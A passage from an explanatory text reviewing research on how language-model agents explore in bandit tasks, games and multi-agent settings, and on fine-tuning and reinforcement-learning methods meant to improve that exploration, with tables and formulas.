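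In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) gave the game to GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3.1, and o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Before every attempt, the prompt listed the rules, the elements found so far and the results of earlier attempts, and the model answered with two elements. Each run lasted 500 attempts. The human scores came from 29,493 people whose games Franziska Brändle and colleagues had analysed in an earlier study.

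| Player | Average number of elements found |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, came close to the human average in an additional test. The comparison probably overstates how well the models did relative to people, because most people made fewer attempts than the models. Nine in ten people stopped before 500 attempts, and the average player made about 159.

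Even the newest of these models, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current models. o1 found five times as many elements as GPT-4o. Memory may explain part of the gap, since players have published lists of the game's recipes online. Pan and colleagues looked for another part of the explanation in how the models chose.

### Unfamiliar elements and promising ones

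A player can have two quite different reasons to pick an element. One is that the player has rarely used it. Pan and colleagues measured this uncertainty as

$$U(e) = \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e + 1}},$$

where $T$ is the number of attempts and $t_e$ is how many of them used element $e$. This is nearly the same as the bonus in UCB.

The other reason is that the element is likely to lead to many more discoveries, which the study calls empowerment. In the game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one, so "human" is far more useful even to a player who has never tried either. The empowerment of a pair is

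$$E(A,B) = P(A \text{ and } B \text{ combine}) \cdot \sum_i P(\text{the result is } i)\, E(i),$$

which multiplies the chance that the pair works by the expected usefulness of what it makes. A neural network from Brändle's study supplied the starting values, and Pan and colleagues raised an element's value after each success and lowered it after each failure. UCB can calculate the first quantity from a table of counts. The second requires knowing something about humans and aliens.

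Pan and colleagues then estimated how strongly each quantity predicted which elements a player picked. People gave weight to both quantities. GPT-4o and the Llama models gave almost no weight to empowerment, while o1 gave more weight to both than people did.

Raising the temperature improved the ordinary models' scores a little. They repeated failed pairs less often and tried more new ones, but most of the new pairs also failed. Temperature increased the weight of uncertainty but had no measurable effect on empowerment. Randomness can lead an agent to unfamiliar options without helping it tell which are promising.

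Advice in the prompt did not clearly help either. Pan and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason step by step, check its past attempts and look for elements that open up new possibilities. It found 43 elements on average, which was not significantly different from its score without the advice.

Even a good guess can fail. In one run, DeepSeek-R1 had found 48 elements by attempt 200 and reasoned at length about what to try next. It considered many pairs, ruled out most because they had already failed, and noticed that it had never combined "city" with "water". It reasoned that this might make a port or a harbor, but the game has no such recipe. Overall, DeepSeek-R1 tried more new pairs that failed than o1 or people did.

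### Does the network decide too early?

The paper's title refers to what happens inside the network. A language model passes each piece of text through a stack of layers (80 in Llama 3.1 70B). For every layer, Pan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that separates the layer's activity into features. They looked for the features that best tracked uncertainty, empowerment and the model's choices.

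The strongest correlation with uncertainty was in layer 2 (0.73), and the strongest with empowerment was in layer 72 (0.55). The feature that best predicted the choice was in layer 1. Pan and colleagues concluded that the model may choose an element before it has worked out which ones are promising. The smaller Llama model, which has 32 layers, showed a similar order, with uncertainty in layer 7, the choice in layer 15 and empowerment in layer 22.

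This evidence is weaker than the title suggests. A feature can predict a choice even if the model makes that choice elsewhere. If a model tends to pick elements it has rarely used, any feature that tracks rare use will predict its choices, and early layers can plausibly detect how often a word has appeared.

Pan and colleagues also changed the features directly. When they switched off the empowerment feature in the larger model, empowerment influenced its choices even less, so the feature seems to affect behaviour. Strengthening the feature did not raise the score, although one might expect it to if the model knew which elements were promising but used that knowledge too late. Switching off the uncertainty feature made most of the model's answers invalid, so that feature must represent much more than uncertainty. Pan and colleagues leave the cause of the "fast thinking" open.

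This explanation fits the success of the reasoning models. When a model writes out its reasoning, the results from its late layers can reach its early layers through the text it has already written. But GPT-4o also reasoned in writing when prompted to, with no clear benefit. The success of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 may therefore come from how they learned to reason, and not just from the extra text.

### Names that help and names that mislead

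Austin and colleagues tested what happens when, unlike in Little Alchemy 2, the meaning of the words is not a fair guide to the rules. In their three-armed bandit, with average payoffs of 75, 50 and 25, they replaced the random strings that labeled the arms with meaningful names. In one version the names were ranks: "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward". In another they were words of praise or blame, such as "excellent" and "awful". In a third, the agent recommended clothes to a customer in a given climate, so that a heavy parka looked like a good choice in the cold.

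Helpful names matched the payoffs, which had no noise. For misleading names, Austin and colleagues swapped the names of the best and worst arms. Each condition had ten runs of ten rounds. The table gives the regret after the final round (turn 9), on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst.

| Names | Qwen3-32B, helpful / misleading | OLMo-3.1, helpful / misleading | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, helpful / misleading |
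|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.04 / 0.79 | 0.13 / 0.27 |
| Praise or blame | 0.09 / 0.29 | 0.28 / 0.51 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Clothes for the climate | 0.04 / 0.86 | 0.07 / 0.91 | 0.07 / 0.56 |

UCB1 ignores names, so its regret is 0.15 in every case. This regret comes entirely from trying each arm once, which loses 25 on the middle arm and 50 on the worst, or 75 out of a possible 500. With helpful rank names, Qwen avoided this loss by choosing "Highest Reward" in all ten rounds of all ten runs. Its prior knowledge replaced exploration, and it did better than any algorithm that has to find the best arm by trial.

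With misleading names, Qwen behaved in much the same way and lost heavily. It tried an average of only 1.7 of the three arms per run. Compared with UCB1, good names can reduce an agent's loss here by at most 0.15, while bad names can increase it by up to 0.85. Qwen beats UCB1 on average only if the names are helpful at least 81 percent of the time, assuming they are fully reversed the rest of the time.

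Longer runs make blind trust even riskier. Trying each arm once still costs 75, but an agent that never leaves the worst arm loses another 50 in every round. Over $T$ rounds, an agent that always obeys the names does better than one that tries every arm once only if the names are right with a probability of more than

$$1 - \frac{75}{50\,T} = 1 - \frac{1.5}{T}.$$

That is 85 percent for 10 rounds and 98.5 percent for 100.

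These results also make agents harder to evaluate. Most benchmarks use sensible names, so an agent can get a perfect score without exploring. Austin and colleagues point out that such a test measures both learning from rewards and trust in names, and a developer cannot tell how much of the score comes from each.

The misleading ranks affected Gemini much less than the other two models, but the comparison was uneven. Austin and colleagues limited Qwen and OLMo to 150 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) and set no limit for Gemini. Gemini could also cover three arms easily. With five arms and misleading ranks, it tried fewer than three on average and its regret rose to 0.60. Ten runs per condition are too few for precise comparisons, though a difference as large as the one between Qwen's 0.00 and 0.79 is hard to attribute to chance.

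### Why a wrong belief survives

Rewards can correct a misleading name quickly only if the agent knows what a good reward looks like. An agent that overrates an arm will keep choosing it and see its actual rewards, but it may have nothing to compare them with. If the arm called "Highest Reward" gives 25, an agent that has tried nothing else can't tell that 25 is the lowest reward available. To find out, it would have to try an arm with a worse-sounding name.

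Austin and colleagues showed this indirectly by making all payoffs negative. The arms now paid −25, −50 and −75, so the differences between them were unchanged and the problem was mathematically the same. With misleading ranks, Qwen's regret fell from 0.79 to 0.17 and OLMo's from 0.79 to 0.28. The models apparently treated a negative payoff as bad enough to try another arm.

In a further test, Austin and colleagues made the model choose the arm with the most attractive name first, set that arm's payoff to a value between −2 and 2, and recorded whether the model then switched. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to switch after a payoff below zero. For Gemini, the effect appeared only in the clothing task. The first payoff can therefore determine whether an agent explores at all, even though the agent has no other payoff to compare it with.

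It is even harder for an agent to correct its estimate of an arm it underrates, because it may never try that arm. In one of the clothing runs, Gemini had to pick a shirt for a customer in a cold climate. It had tried a flannel shirt twice, averaging 25, and a midweight T-shirt four times, averaging 50. The best item was a tank top, which had a reward of 75 and which Gemini had never tried. In its reasoning, Gemini mentioned the need to balance exploration and exploitation, but then dismissed the tank top as "objectively the worst choice" for the cold.

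Four rounds remained. Suppose the tank top's payoff could only be 75 or 25. If it was 75, trying the tank top and staying with it would gain 100 compared with the T-shirt. If it was 25, trying it once would lose 25. Trying it was worthwhile if its chance of being the best item was more than one in five. A tank top in cold weather may well fall below that threshold, so Gemini's choice was not absurd. In the next round, however, it went back to the flannel shirt because flannel suits the cold. This was partly excusable because the prompt described the payoffs as random and showed only averages, so Gemini could not see that both flannel trials had returned exactly 25. Even so, it tried the flannel shirt a third time despite the poor results, when it had never tried the tank top.

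A warning in the prompt helps somewhat. When Austin and colleagues told Qwen that names might be misleading, its regret with misleading ranks fell from 0.79 to 0.47. When they also told it to explore, regret fell to 0.25 and Qwen tried all three arms in every run. But when the names were helpful, the same two instructions removed the benefit of Qwen's prior knowledge, raising its regret from 0.00 to 0.17, slightly above UCB1's. A developer can use such a prompt if they know the names are unreliable, but otherwise they still have to decide how far to trust the names.

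### Two partners and an early favourite

An agent can also get stuck without misleading names, because one option does well at the start. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* tests this with an agent that has to delegate easy arithmetic questions, such as "What is 10 + 32?", to one of two neutrally named partners. Peer A answers correctly with probability 0.6 and Peer B with probability 0.5. Each run lasts 50 rounds, and in every round the prompt shows how often the agent has chosen each partner and how often that partner was right.

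The researchers ran the test 30 times each with Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and counted how often each agent chose Peer A. UCB favored Peer A, the better partner, but kept checking Peer B, so its counts had a single peak on Peer A's side. The language models' counts had two peaks, one near 0 and one near 50, because in most runs the model picked a favorite within a few rounds and gave it almost all the remaining questions.

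The runs in the peak near 50 favored the better partner, so only the peak near 0 is a problem. It resembles GPT-4's suffix failures with the five buttons. The runs near 0 failed even though the prompt summarized the results, asked the model to reason carefully and warned that a partner with few attempts might be underexplored. A similar prompt had worked for GPT-4 with the buttons, but the gap there was 0.2 instead of 0.1.

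With a gap of 0.1, even a careful agent can misjudge which partner is better after 50 rounds. If it gave each partner 25 questions, the worse partner would still have the better record about one time in five. An agent that always chose Peer B would also get only five fewer correct answers on average. How early the models stopped checking is therefore more worrying than the size of the error.

The two peaks remained when the gap between the peers' accuracy was wider. When Peer A was right only 10 percent of the time and Peer B 50 percent, Qwen still gave Peer A nearly all the questions in many runs. The researchers attribute this to overreaction to early results. But Peer A would rarely have started well at that accuracy, so Qwen may have preferred the peer named first. GPT-5 spread its choices more than the other two models in several settings, though much less than UCB.

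The researchers then tested whether Qwen lacked a good strategy or could not carry one out. They set the success rates to 0.6 and 0.4 and counted a run as locked in if the agent chose the worse partner in most of the last ten rounds.

| Who chooses | Runs locked in on the worse partner |
|---|---|
| Qwen with the ordinary prompt | 50% |
| Qwen with the UCB formula in the prompt | 23% |
| Qwen with UCB scores from a calculator | 0% |
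| UCB alone | 0% |

With the ordinary prompt, Qwen ended up with the better partner no more often than if it had picked one at random at the start and never switched. The formula removed about half of the failures, so part of the problem was that Qwen lacked a strategy. The calculator removed the rest, which suggests that Qwen also had trouble with the arithmetic. With the calculator, its regret was almost the same as UCB's. The test covered only Qwen, a small model from 2024, so it does not show whether GPT-5 would need the calculator.

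### What a bad favourite costs a team

In a team, one agent's choice of partner also affects what the others can learn. The same paper tests this with ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B that answer questions together. Each question comes with ten passages, two of which contain the evidence, and each agent sees only one. Over five rounds, every agent picks a partner, reads that partner's latest answer and revises its own. The researchers shuffle the passages among the agents for every question, so no partner is reliably the best.

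An agent that always consults the same partner will usually miss the evidence. If several agents favour the same partner, the team mostly sees that partner's passage and leaves the others unread. Letting agents choose their own partners did not improve accuracy, and at first it reduced it. On the first 300 questions, these agents gave the exact answer 22.6 percent of the time after five rounds, compared with 27.3 percent for agents that picked partners at random. On the next 300 questions, the two methods were about equal, at 24.3 and 23.8 percent. Describing the partners' records in words instead of numbers made no difference.

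The paper's remedy, MACE, takes the choice of partner away from the language model. It predicts the benefit of talking to each possible partner from a few numbers, including the partner's past record and how much its answer differs from the agent's own. It then adds a bonus for uncertainty, as UCB does. Teams that used MACE reached 31.3 percent on the first 300 questions and 26.9 percent on the rest. On the first 300, MACE without the bonus reached only 21.0 percent, while plain UCB1 reached 29.3 percent. Most of the gain over the agents' own choices thus came from exploring, and less came from the additional information about partners.

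Another team combined GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which differ greatly in ability. The models answered difficult multiple-choice science questions, and here the agents did have a best partner to find. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the first 99 questions, before any conversation and after three rounds.

| Agent | Before talking | Chose its own partners | Random partners | MACE |
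|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58–64 | 66 | 71 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 33 | 44 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28 | 27 | 40 | 49 |
| Mistral 7B | 10 | 47 | 34 | 42 |
| Team average | 33–34 | 43 | 47 | 54 |

GPT-5 chose Qwen in 294 of 297 conversations, which the researchers see as premature commitment to an arbitrary favourite. Qwen was a reasonable first choice, because it was the most accurate of the three partners before any conversation. After one round, Mistral was right 46 percent of the time and Qwen only 24 percent, but GPT-5 stayed with Qwen. This may have done little harm, since GPT-5 was more accurate than any of its partners throughout.

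The weaker agents lost much more. Qwen and Llama had access to a partner that was right about twice as often as they were, yet they did no better after three rounds of conversation. They had apparently settled on the wrong partners. Mistral improved about as much as it did in a separate test that always paired it with GPT-5, so it had probably settled on the right one. Locking in on a good partner can therefore help, but the team had no reliable way to ensure that each agent did so.

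The damage varied with the task. On difficult mathematics problems, the same four models did better with partners they chose than with random ones (62 against 56 percent on the first set), though MACE did slightly better than both, at 64 percent. MACE received feedback after each round on how good the agents' answers were. The agents that chose for themselves also saw their partners' records, but a team working on a real problem would often have no such feedback, making it harder to notice that a favoured partner was a poor choice.

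The choice of partner also matters less when the partners are similar. The researchers repeated the science test with GPT-5, GPT-4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, whose initial scores were much closer together. The agents' own choices led to about the same regret as MACE, with team averages of 73 and 75 percent on the first set of questions.

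## Training models to explore

The remedies so far changed what a model reads before it chooses, by giving it a summary, a hint or a formula. A developer can also change the model itself by continuing its training on exploration problems, which researchers call fine-tuning. In imitation, the model learns to predict a good algorithm's choices from records of them. In reinforcement learning, it learns from the rewards of its own choices. Both methods are meant to teach the model a way of exploring that it can use on problems it has never seen. Three studies tested this on bandits, all with models released in 2024.

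### Learning from records of UCB

*EVOLVE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) introduces BanditBench, a collection of text-based bandit problems. Sixteen are ordinary bandits with 5 or 20 arms, in easy and hard versions. The other two are contextual bandits, in which the agent recommends one of 10 or 30 films to each of a series of users. The prompt gives each user's age, job, location and tastes. The payoffs come from real film ratings, simplified so that they depend linearly on five numbers describing the user's taste. This linear relationship suits LinUCB, a version of UCB that predicts payoffs by linear regression.

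Nie and colleagues first tried to help the model without training it. The harness calculated each arm's estimated payoff and UCB bonus and put both in the prompt, so the model only had to add the two numbers for each arm and pick the arm with the largest sum.

They also fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Gemini 1.5 Pro, in three steps:

1. UCB played 50 complete games of an ordinary bandit, or LinUCB played 200 games of film recommendation.
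2. The researchers cut each game into single decisions. Each training example paired the prompt that a model would see in that round with the arm that the algorithm chose.
3. Training adjusted the model's weights to make the algorithm's choice more probable after that prompt.

Nie and colleagues scored the agents by comparing every pair on every problem, with 30 runs each. An agent won a comparison if its total reward was higher by a statistically significant margin. Neither agent won a tie, so even UCB's win rate did not reach 100 percent.

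| Agent | Wins on ordinary bandits (%) | Wins on film recommendation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, raw history | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| Flash, summary | 34.8 | – |
| Flash, UCB's numbers in the prompt | 32.2 | 46.4 |
| Pro, raw history | 45.5 | 7.1 |
| Pro, summary | 60.0 | – |
| Pro, UCB's numbers in the prompt | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| Fine-tuned Flash, raw history | 65.6 | 28.6 |
| Fine-tuned Flash, UCB's numbers in the prompt | 28.3 | 89.3 |
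| UCB or LinUCB | 90.6 | 96.4 |

The fine-tuned Flash beat the larger Pro on both kinds of problem. On ordinary bandits it used only the raw history, with no outside calculation, so it must have learned something about how to keep track of past results as well as how to choose. It beat Pro by a small margin but was much better than Flash without fine-tuning.

The lead was much larger on film recommendation, but the harness still ran the regression and put the results in the prompt. When Nie and colleagues removed those numbers, the same fine-tuned model fell from 89.3 to 28.6 percent, because it had learned to use LinUCB's calculations and could not replace them.

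In the table, Flash did worse on ordinary bandits after training with UCB's numbers than with no training at all. Nie and colleagues suggest that a raw record gives the model more to learn from. But UCB's choice follows from those numbers by simple addition, so it is puzzling that the model did not learn it. The numbers also did not help two much smaller models, Gemma 2B and 9B, which won less than 5 percent of their comparisons when given them.

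The training carried over to harder problems. After learning from easy games with 5 arms, Flash won 48 percent of its comparisons on hard games with 20 arms, against 34 percent for the untrained Flash with a summary. Across the whole collection, training on the hard games worked better than training on the easy ones.

Pro was a fairly weak baseline, however. On the bandits that pay 0 or 1, UCB chose the best arm in 65 percent of 1,000 rounds. Pro with a summary did so in 24 percent, and the untrained Flash in 11 percent. Pro spread its first 100 choices almost as evenly as UCB did, but then made much less use of what it had found.

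### Three faults in Gemma 2

A developer who knows why a model explores badly can choose training that addresses the cause. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) looked for causes in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Their main test was a bandit with 10 coloured buttons and 50 rounds. The buttons' true average payoffs varied around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and each payoff included random noise with the same standard deviation.

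The most widespread fault was greediness. On average, the 2B model tried only 4 of the 10 buttons per run, and the larger models tried 6.5. Without written reasoning, all three models tried about 2.5. They did most of this exploring in the first 10 rounds, then stayed with the best button they had found. Doubling the length of the run made no difference. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models behaved similarly. Wording also mattered, as the 27B model tried almost 9 of the 10 buttons when they had numbers instead of colours.

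The 2B model also copied actions that were repeated in its history. Schmied and colleagues gave it histories of random choices with the last action repeated up to 100 times. It chose the repeated action 96 percent of the time, even though the history showed a better one. The 27B model did so only 14 percent of the time. They suspect that small models copy because they were trained to predict text, where repetition is often a good guess.

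The last fault is the knowing-doing gap, in which a model works out the right action and then takes another. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27B model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate every button's value and act on the result. The model identified the right button in about 90 percent of rounds (the paper also gives 87 and 89 percent), but it pressed that button in only 22 percent of all rounds. In 58 percent, it identified the right button but pressed the best of those it had already tried.

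Because of how it is scored, this gap reflects only one kind of mistake. UCB gives an untried button an infinite value, so the right choice and the best already-tried choice can differ only while some button remains untried. The 58 percent therefore consists entirely of rounds in which the model calculated that it should press a new button and did not. A single button left untried can add a failure in every remaining round of a run. The figure shows that the model persistently avoided new buttons, but it doesn't measure how often the model would ignore its own calculations in other situations. Stronger wording in the prompt, including a reminder that infinite values always come first, did not eliminate the problem.

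### Rewarding the model's own choices

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning. Each cycle worked as follows:

1. The model played 50 rounds on each of 16 bandits, drawn from a pool of 512. Before each choice it wrote up to 256 tokens of reasoning.
2. The harness returned the button's payoff, or a penalty of 5 if the response named no valid button.
3. For each response, the training procedure added up the rewards from that round to the end of the game and compared the total with what was typical. A press that paid badly but led to better presses later could therefore still earn credit.
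4. The procedure made the text of above-average responses more probable and that of below-average responses less probable. It limited the size of each change and kept the model close to its original version.

After 30,000 updates, the share of buttons the 2B model tried on bandits it had not seen was about 12 percentage points higher. That share fell at first and recovered only later in training. The model's regret also fell, and it copied the repeated action in 67 percent of cases, down from 96 percent. The results for the 9B model were less clear, and in one comparison the untrained version had lower regret. Schmied and colleagues suggest that the extra exploration lost more reward than the model could recover in 50 rounds.

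They also conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap. But they trained the smaller models and measured the gap in the untrained 27B model, because the smaller ones could not calculate UCB's values well enough. Their evidence is that the trained models chose better, which could have happened for other reasons.

Adding a direct incentive to explore helped more. The 2B model received an extra reward of 1 the first time it tried each button in a game, and its coverage rose to about 70 percent, from about 50 percent with ordinary training. Its regret also moved closer to UCB's.

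The largest improvement came when the harness made the agent press every button once before it could choose freely, which lowered regret at every model size. Schmied and colleagues infer that the models act well once they have enough information and fail mainly at collecting it.

That inference calls for caution because the greedy algorithm also tries every button once and still often gets stuck on a bad one. Neither the forced round nor the bonus for untried buttons gives an agent a reason to retest a button, and an agent can have low regret over 50 rounds without retesting.

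Training the model to imitate a good algorithm worked at least as well as training it on reward. Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned the 2B model on 32,000 games played by UCB, and its regret came close to UCB's. Including UCB's calculations in the game records, rather than only its choices, made little difference.

### Lower regret, more abandoned arms

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, asked whether models with lower regret had really learned to explore. They trained two Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on five-armed bandits of 50 rounds. The payoffs followed the same pattern as in Schmied's experiment, and the prompt summarized the history. The study compared four methods:

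- Payoff reward: the model earns the arm's actual, noisy payoff.
- Value reward: the model earns the arm's true average, rescaled so that the worst arm gives 0 and the best gives 1. This removes the luck from the signal.
- Matching reward: the model earns 1 if it picks the arm that UCB would pick and 0 otherwise. It is free to reason in any way that leads there.
- Worked examples: the model imitates some 32,000 written solutions that calculate UCB's values step by step.

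Each agent then played 64 games of 300 rounds, six times the training length. The table gives the results for the 7B model. The last column counts suffix failures from round 150 on.

| Agent | Average reward, first 50 rounds | Average reward, 300 rounds | Chose the best arm (%) | Suffix failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.91 | 1.01 | 71.7 | 25.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.77 | 1.00 | 78.5 | 0.0 |
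| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 80.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.55 | 0.79 | 63.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, payoff reward | 0.81 | 1.01 | 79.8 | 4.7 |
| Qwen, value reward | 0.84 | 1.01 | 81.1 | 6.2 |
| Qwen, matching reward | 0.92 | 1.05 | 85.7 | 9.4 |
| Qwen, worked examples | 0.92 | 1.05 | 81.3 | 6.2 |

Every training method raised the average reward well above that of the untrained model, and the two models that learned from UCB did slightly better than UCB. But every trained model sometimes abandoned the best arm, which the untrained model had never done, and the one with the highest average reward did so most often.

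Both can happen at once. For example, suppose two arms have average payoffs that differ by 0.2, and two agents each play ten games of 300 rounds. The cautious agent keeps checking the worse arm, while the bold one settles early, usually on the better arm.

| | Cautious agent | Bold agent |
|---|---|---|
| Games that end on the wrong arm | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Rounds on the worse arm in a good game | 90 | 30 |
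| Rounds on the worse arm in a failed game | – | 290 |
| Average regret after 300 rounds | 18 | 11.2 |

The bold agent saves 60 rounds of checking in each of nine games, which at first outweighs its losses in the one game it fails. But even if neither agent makes another mistake in its good games, the bold agent keeps losing 0.2 per round in the failed game, which adds 0.02 per round to its average regret. The two agents are level by round 640, and by round 3,000 the bold agent's average regret is about 65, while the cautious agent's is still 18.

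Something similar may have happened to the model with the matching reward. It chose an inferior arm in about 43 of 300 rounds on average, and its six failed games could account for up to 28 of those. Chen and colleagues found that, within a game, the trained models tended to choose the best arm either almost always or hardly ever, much as the agents in the delegation test fixed on one partner.

Some suffix failures do little harm, however, because the arms' averages were random and the best arm was sometimes only a little better than the next. This helps explain how the greedy algorithm could fail in a quarter of its games and still earn slightly more than Thompson sampling, which never failed.

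The evidence that training increases failures is also weak. Each agent played 64 games, so the trained models' failure rates correspond to three to six failed games, while the untrained model had none. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as six to none about 3 percent of the time, and three to none about a quarter of the time.

Training does not always make failures more common. The untrained 3B model failed in 12.5 percent of its games. Three of the four training methods lowered that rate, and the fourth, the matching reward, raised it to 17.2 percent. The 7B model had no failures before training because it explored too much, choosing the leading arm in only 49 percent of the first 50 rounds.

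This also helps reconcile Chen's results with Schmied's, in which reinforcement learning increased exploration. Gemma 2B started out too greedy and Qwen 7B not greedy enough, and training moved both towards a level of exploration that earns more reward in a 50-round game. The two studies also measured different things. An agent can raise its coverage by pressing every button once and still abandon the best one afterwards.

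### Why a model becomes greedier than its teacher

In the first 50 rounds, the greedy algorithm and UCB earned the same average reward, 0.91. The difference appeared only in later rounds, which the training games did not include. Rewarding a model for its performance over 50 rounds therefore does little to encourage UCB's additional exploration.

The payoff and value rewards also discounted future payoffs by 5 percent per round. A payoff 20 rounds away counted for only about a third as much as an immediate one, so a trial had to yield benefits soon to be worthwhile.

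The matching reward avoids this problem because it is given immediately after each choice. But UCB itself picks the leading arm in 83 percent of the first 50 rounds, so a model that always picks the leading arm can collect most of the reward without learning when to explore. Chen and colleagues describe the rare exploratory choices as a weak signal that the common greedy ones drown out.

The model's written reasoning shows what it learned instead. In 98 percent of its responses it used a formula that looks like UCB's but has one change:

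$$\text{UCB: } \bar{\mu}(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n(a)}} \qquad\qquad \text{learned: } \bar{\mu}(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln\,(n(a)+1)}{n(a)}}$$

As before, $n(a)$ counts the agent's trials of arm $a$. The UCB teacher used $C = 0.5$. UCB's bonus for an arm grows with $t$ while the agent goes without trying it, but the learned bonus stays the same because it depends only on the arm's own trials.

Suppose an agent has tried the first of two arms twice, with an average reward of 0.2, and has played the second ever since, with an average of 0.9. UCB gives the first arm a bonus of 0.70 at round 50 and 0.79 at round 150. By round 150 the second arm's bonus has shrunk to 0.09, and shortly afterwards UCB tries the first arm again. With the same constant, the learned formula gives the first arm a bonus of 0.37 in every round. Its total stays at 0.57, below the second arm's average of 0.9, so the agent never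 tries it again.

Early in training, the model sometimes wrote the correct formula but often got the square roots and logarithms wrong. Chen and colleagues think the training procedure then penalized the formula for the arithmetic errors. A calculator might have prevented this, though they did not test one.

Training on worked examples kept the model closer to UCB's actual choices, but the skill did not transfer well to new kinds of payoffs. A model trained only on payoffs of 0 and 1 made systematic errors when payoffs were negative, and then disregarded its own results. In one such test, 78 percent of its choices were not the arm it had calculated to have the highest value. Training on the algorithm had therefore created a knowing-doing gap. The model trained with the matching reward performed better under the changed payoffs.

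Greedy choices hurt performance more when the payoffs grew noisier while the differences between the arms stayed small, because early results were then a poor guide to which arm was best. Models trained on less noisy payoffs did badly. Training with the payoff reward, the least successful method on the original problem, had a slight advantage in this noisier setting.

### When every attempt fails

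In a task whose only reward lies at the end, training can stall because the agent never gets that far.

*Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of primary-school science experiments. The task is to turn on a red light bulb, and the instructions are to focus on the bulb and then build a circuit. The bulb is in another room, but the agent follows the instructions literally and tries to focus on it. This fails, and the agent does the same in its next attempt.

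The training method in this example was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and gives attempt $i$, with total reward $R_i$, the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every attempt fails in the same way, the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task. For example, if an agent has a one in a thousand chance of finding the bulb and finishing the circuit, and training uses groups of eight attempts, more than 99 percent of the groups will contain no success. This is the same problem as in DeepSea, except that the failure to explore also blocks the training that might have corrected it.

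Liu and colleagues' method, EMPO², lets the agent carry information from one failed attempt to the next:

1. After each attempt, the model writes a short tip about what happened, for example that it searched the kitchen and bathroom without finding a green wire. The harness stores the tip.
2. In some later attempts, the harness adds up to ten relevant tips to the prompt. The agent can then avoid repeating a failed search.
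3. The agent also earns a reward of $1/n$ for reaching a situation that differs from those in its memory, where $n$ counts similar past situations. Attempts that fail can therefore still differ in reward.
4. For some of the attempts made with tips, the training procedure removes the tips from the prompt and trains the model to take the successful actions without them. The model gradually stops needing the notes.

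The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on five versions of each task and tested it on 20 others, without tips. Scores in ScienceWorld range from −100 to 100. The untrained model averaged −61, GRPO raised this to 33, and EMPO² reached 76. On the task of powering an electrical component, as in the light bulb example, GRPO scored 15 and EMPO² scored 94. Seven tasks reached the maximum score. A few barely benefited; for example, the score for measuring a melting point rose only from 20 to 28.

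The large gap on the electrical task suggests that GRPO had stalled because it explored too little, not because the task was beyond a 7B model. The main comparison added the tips and the novelty reward together, which makes it harder to tell which of them produced the improvement. On two tasks, results got worse when Liu and colleagues left out either the training with tips in the prompt or the training with tips removed, so the tips contributed something beyond the novelty reward.

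### Paying for information that is useful later

Ordinary training also undervalues exploration when it scores each attempt separately. An agent may spend its first attempt finding out where everything is, fail, and then succeed at once on its second, but the first attempt still counts only as a failure.

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed how an agent's actions are rewarded in training. The agent gets up to three attempts at the same task and writes a reflection after each failure. An action gets credit for the reward from its own attempt, plus 60 percent of the reward from the next attempt and 36 percent from the one after. A failed search that makes the second attempt succeed therefore gets more than half the credit of an immediate success.

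With this change, the small model Qwen3-4B solved more tasks than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same number of training attempts. The gain was 11 percentage points on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Sokoban shows the whole board, so its gain must come from learning from planning mistakes rather than from uncovering hidden information. Minesweeper and WebShop hide information, so their gains are better evidence that the agent learned to look for it.

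Developers can also reward exploration directly. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) list the places, objects and possible actions an agent should discover in a simulated environment, and measure what share of them it finds. They report that agents trained only to complete tasks often stop exploring early or keep returning to the same few things. Alternating between rewarding completed tasks and rewarding this coverage improved both. The method needs a list of what there is to find. Developers can take one from a simulator but would rarely have one for a real website or building, so the trained agent has to explore such places without having been trained on them.

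## Giving part of the exploration to a classical algorithm

A developer cannot train a model in advance for every website or customer it will meet, but can leave the model unchanged and let a classical algorithm decide when to explore. The calculator that kept Qwen from settling on the worse partner was a small example, since Qwen only had to read the scores and name a partner. But a calculator needs numbers. Arumugam and Griffiths tried to extend the idea to tasks described in ordinary language by having language models carry out the steps of posterior sampling.

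### Three models and one algorithm

Posterior sampling, introduced earlier, draws one complete guess about the environment at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. If $\mathcal{M}$ stands for a description of where each action leads and what it pays, and $D_k$ for everything the agent has observed before episode $k$, the guess is

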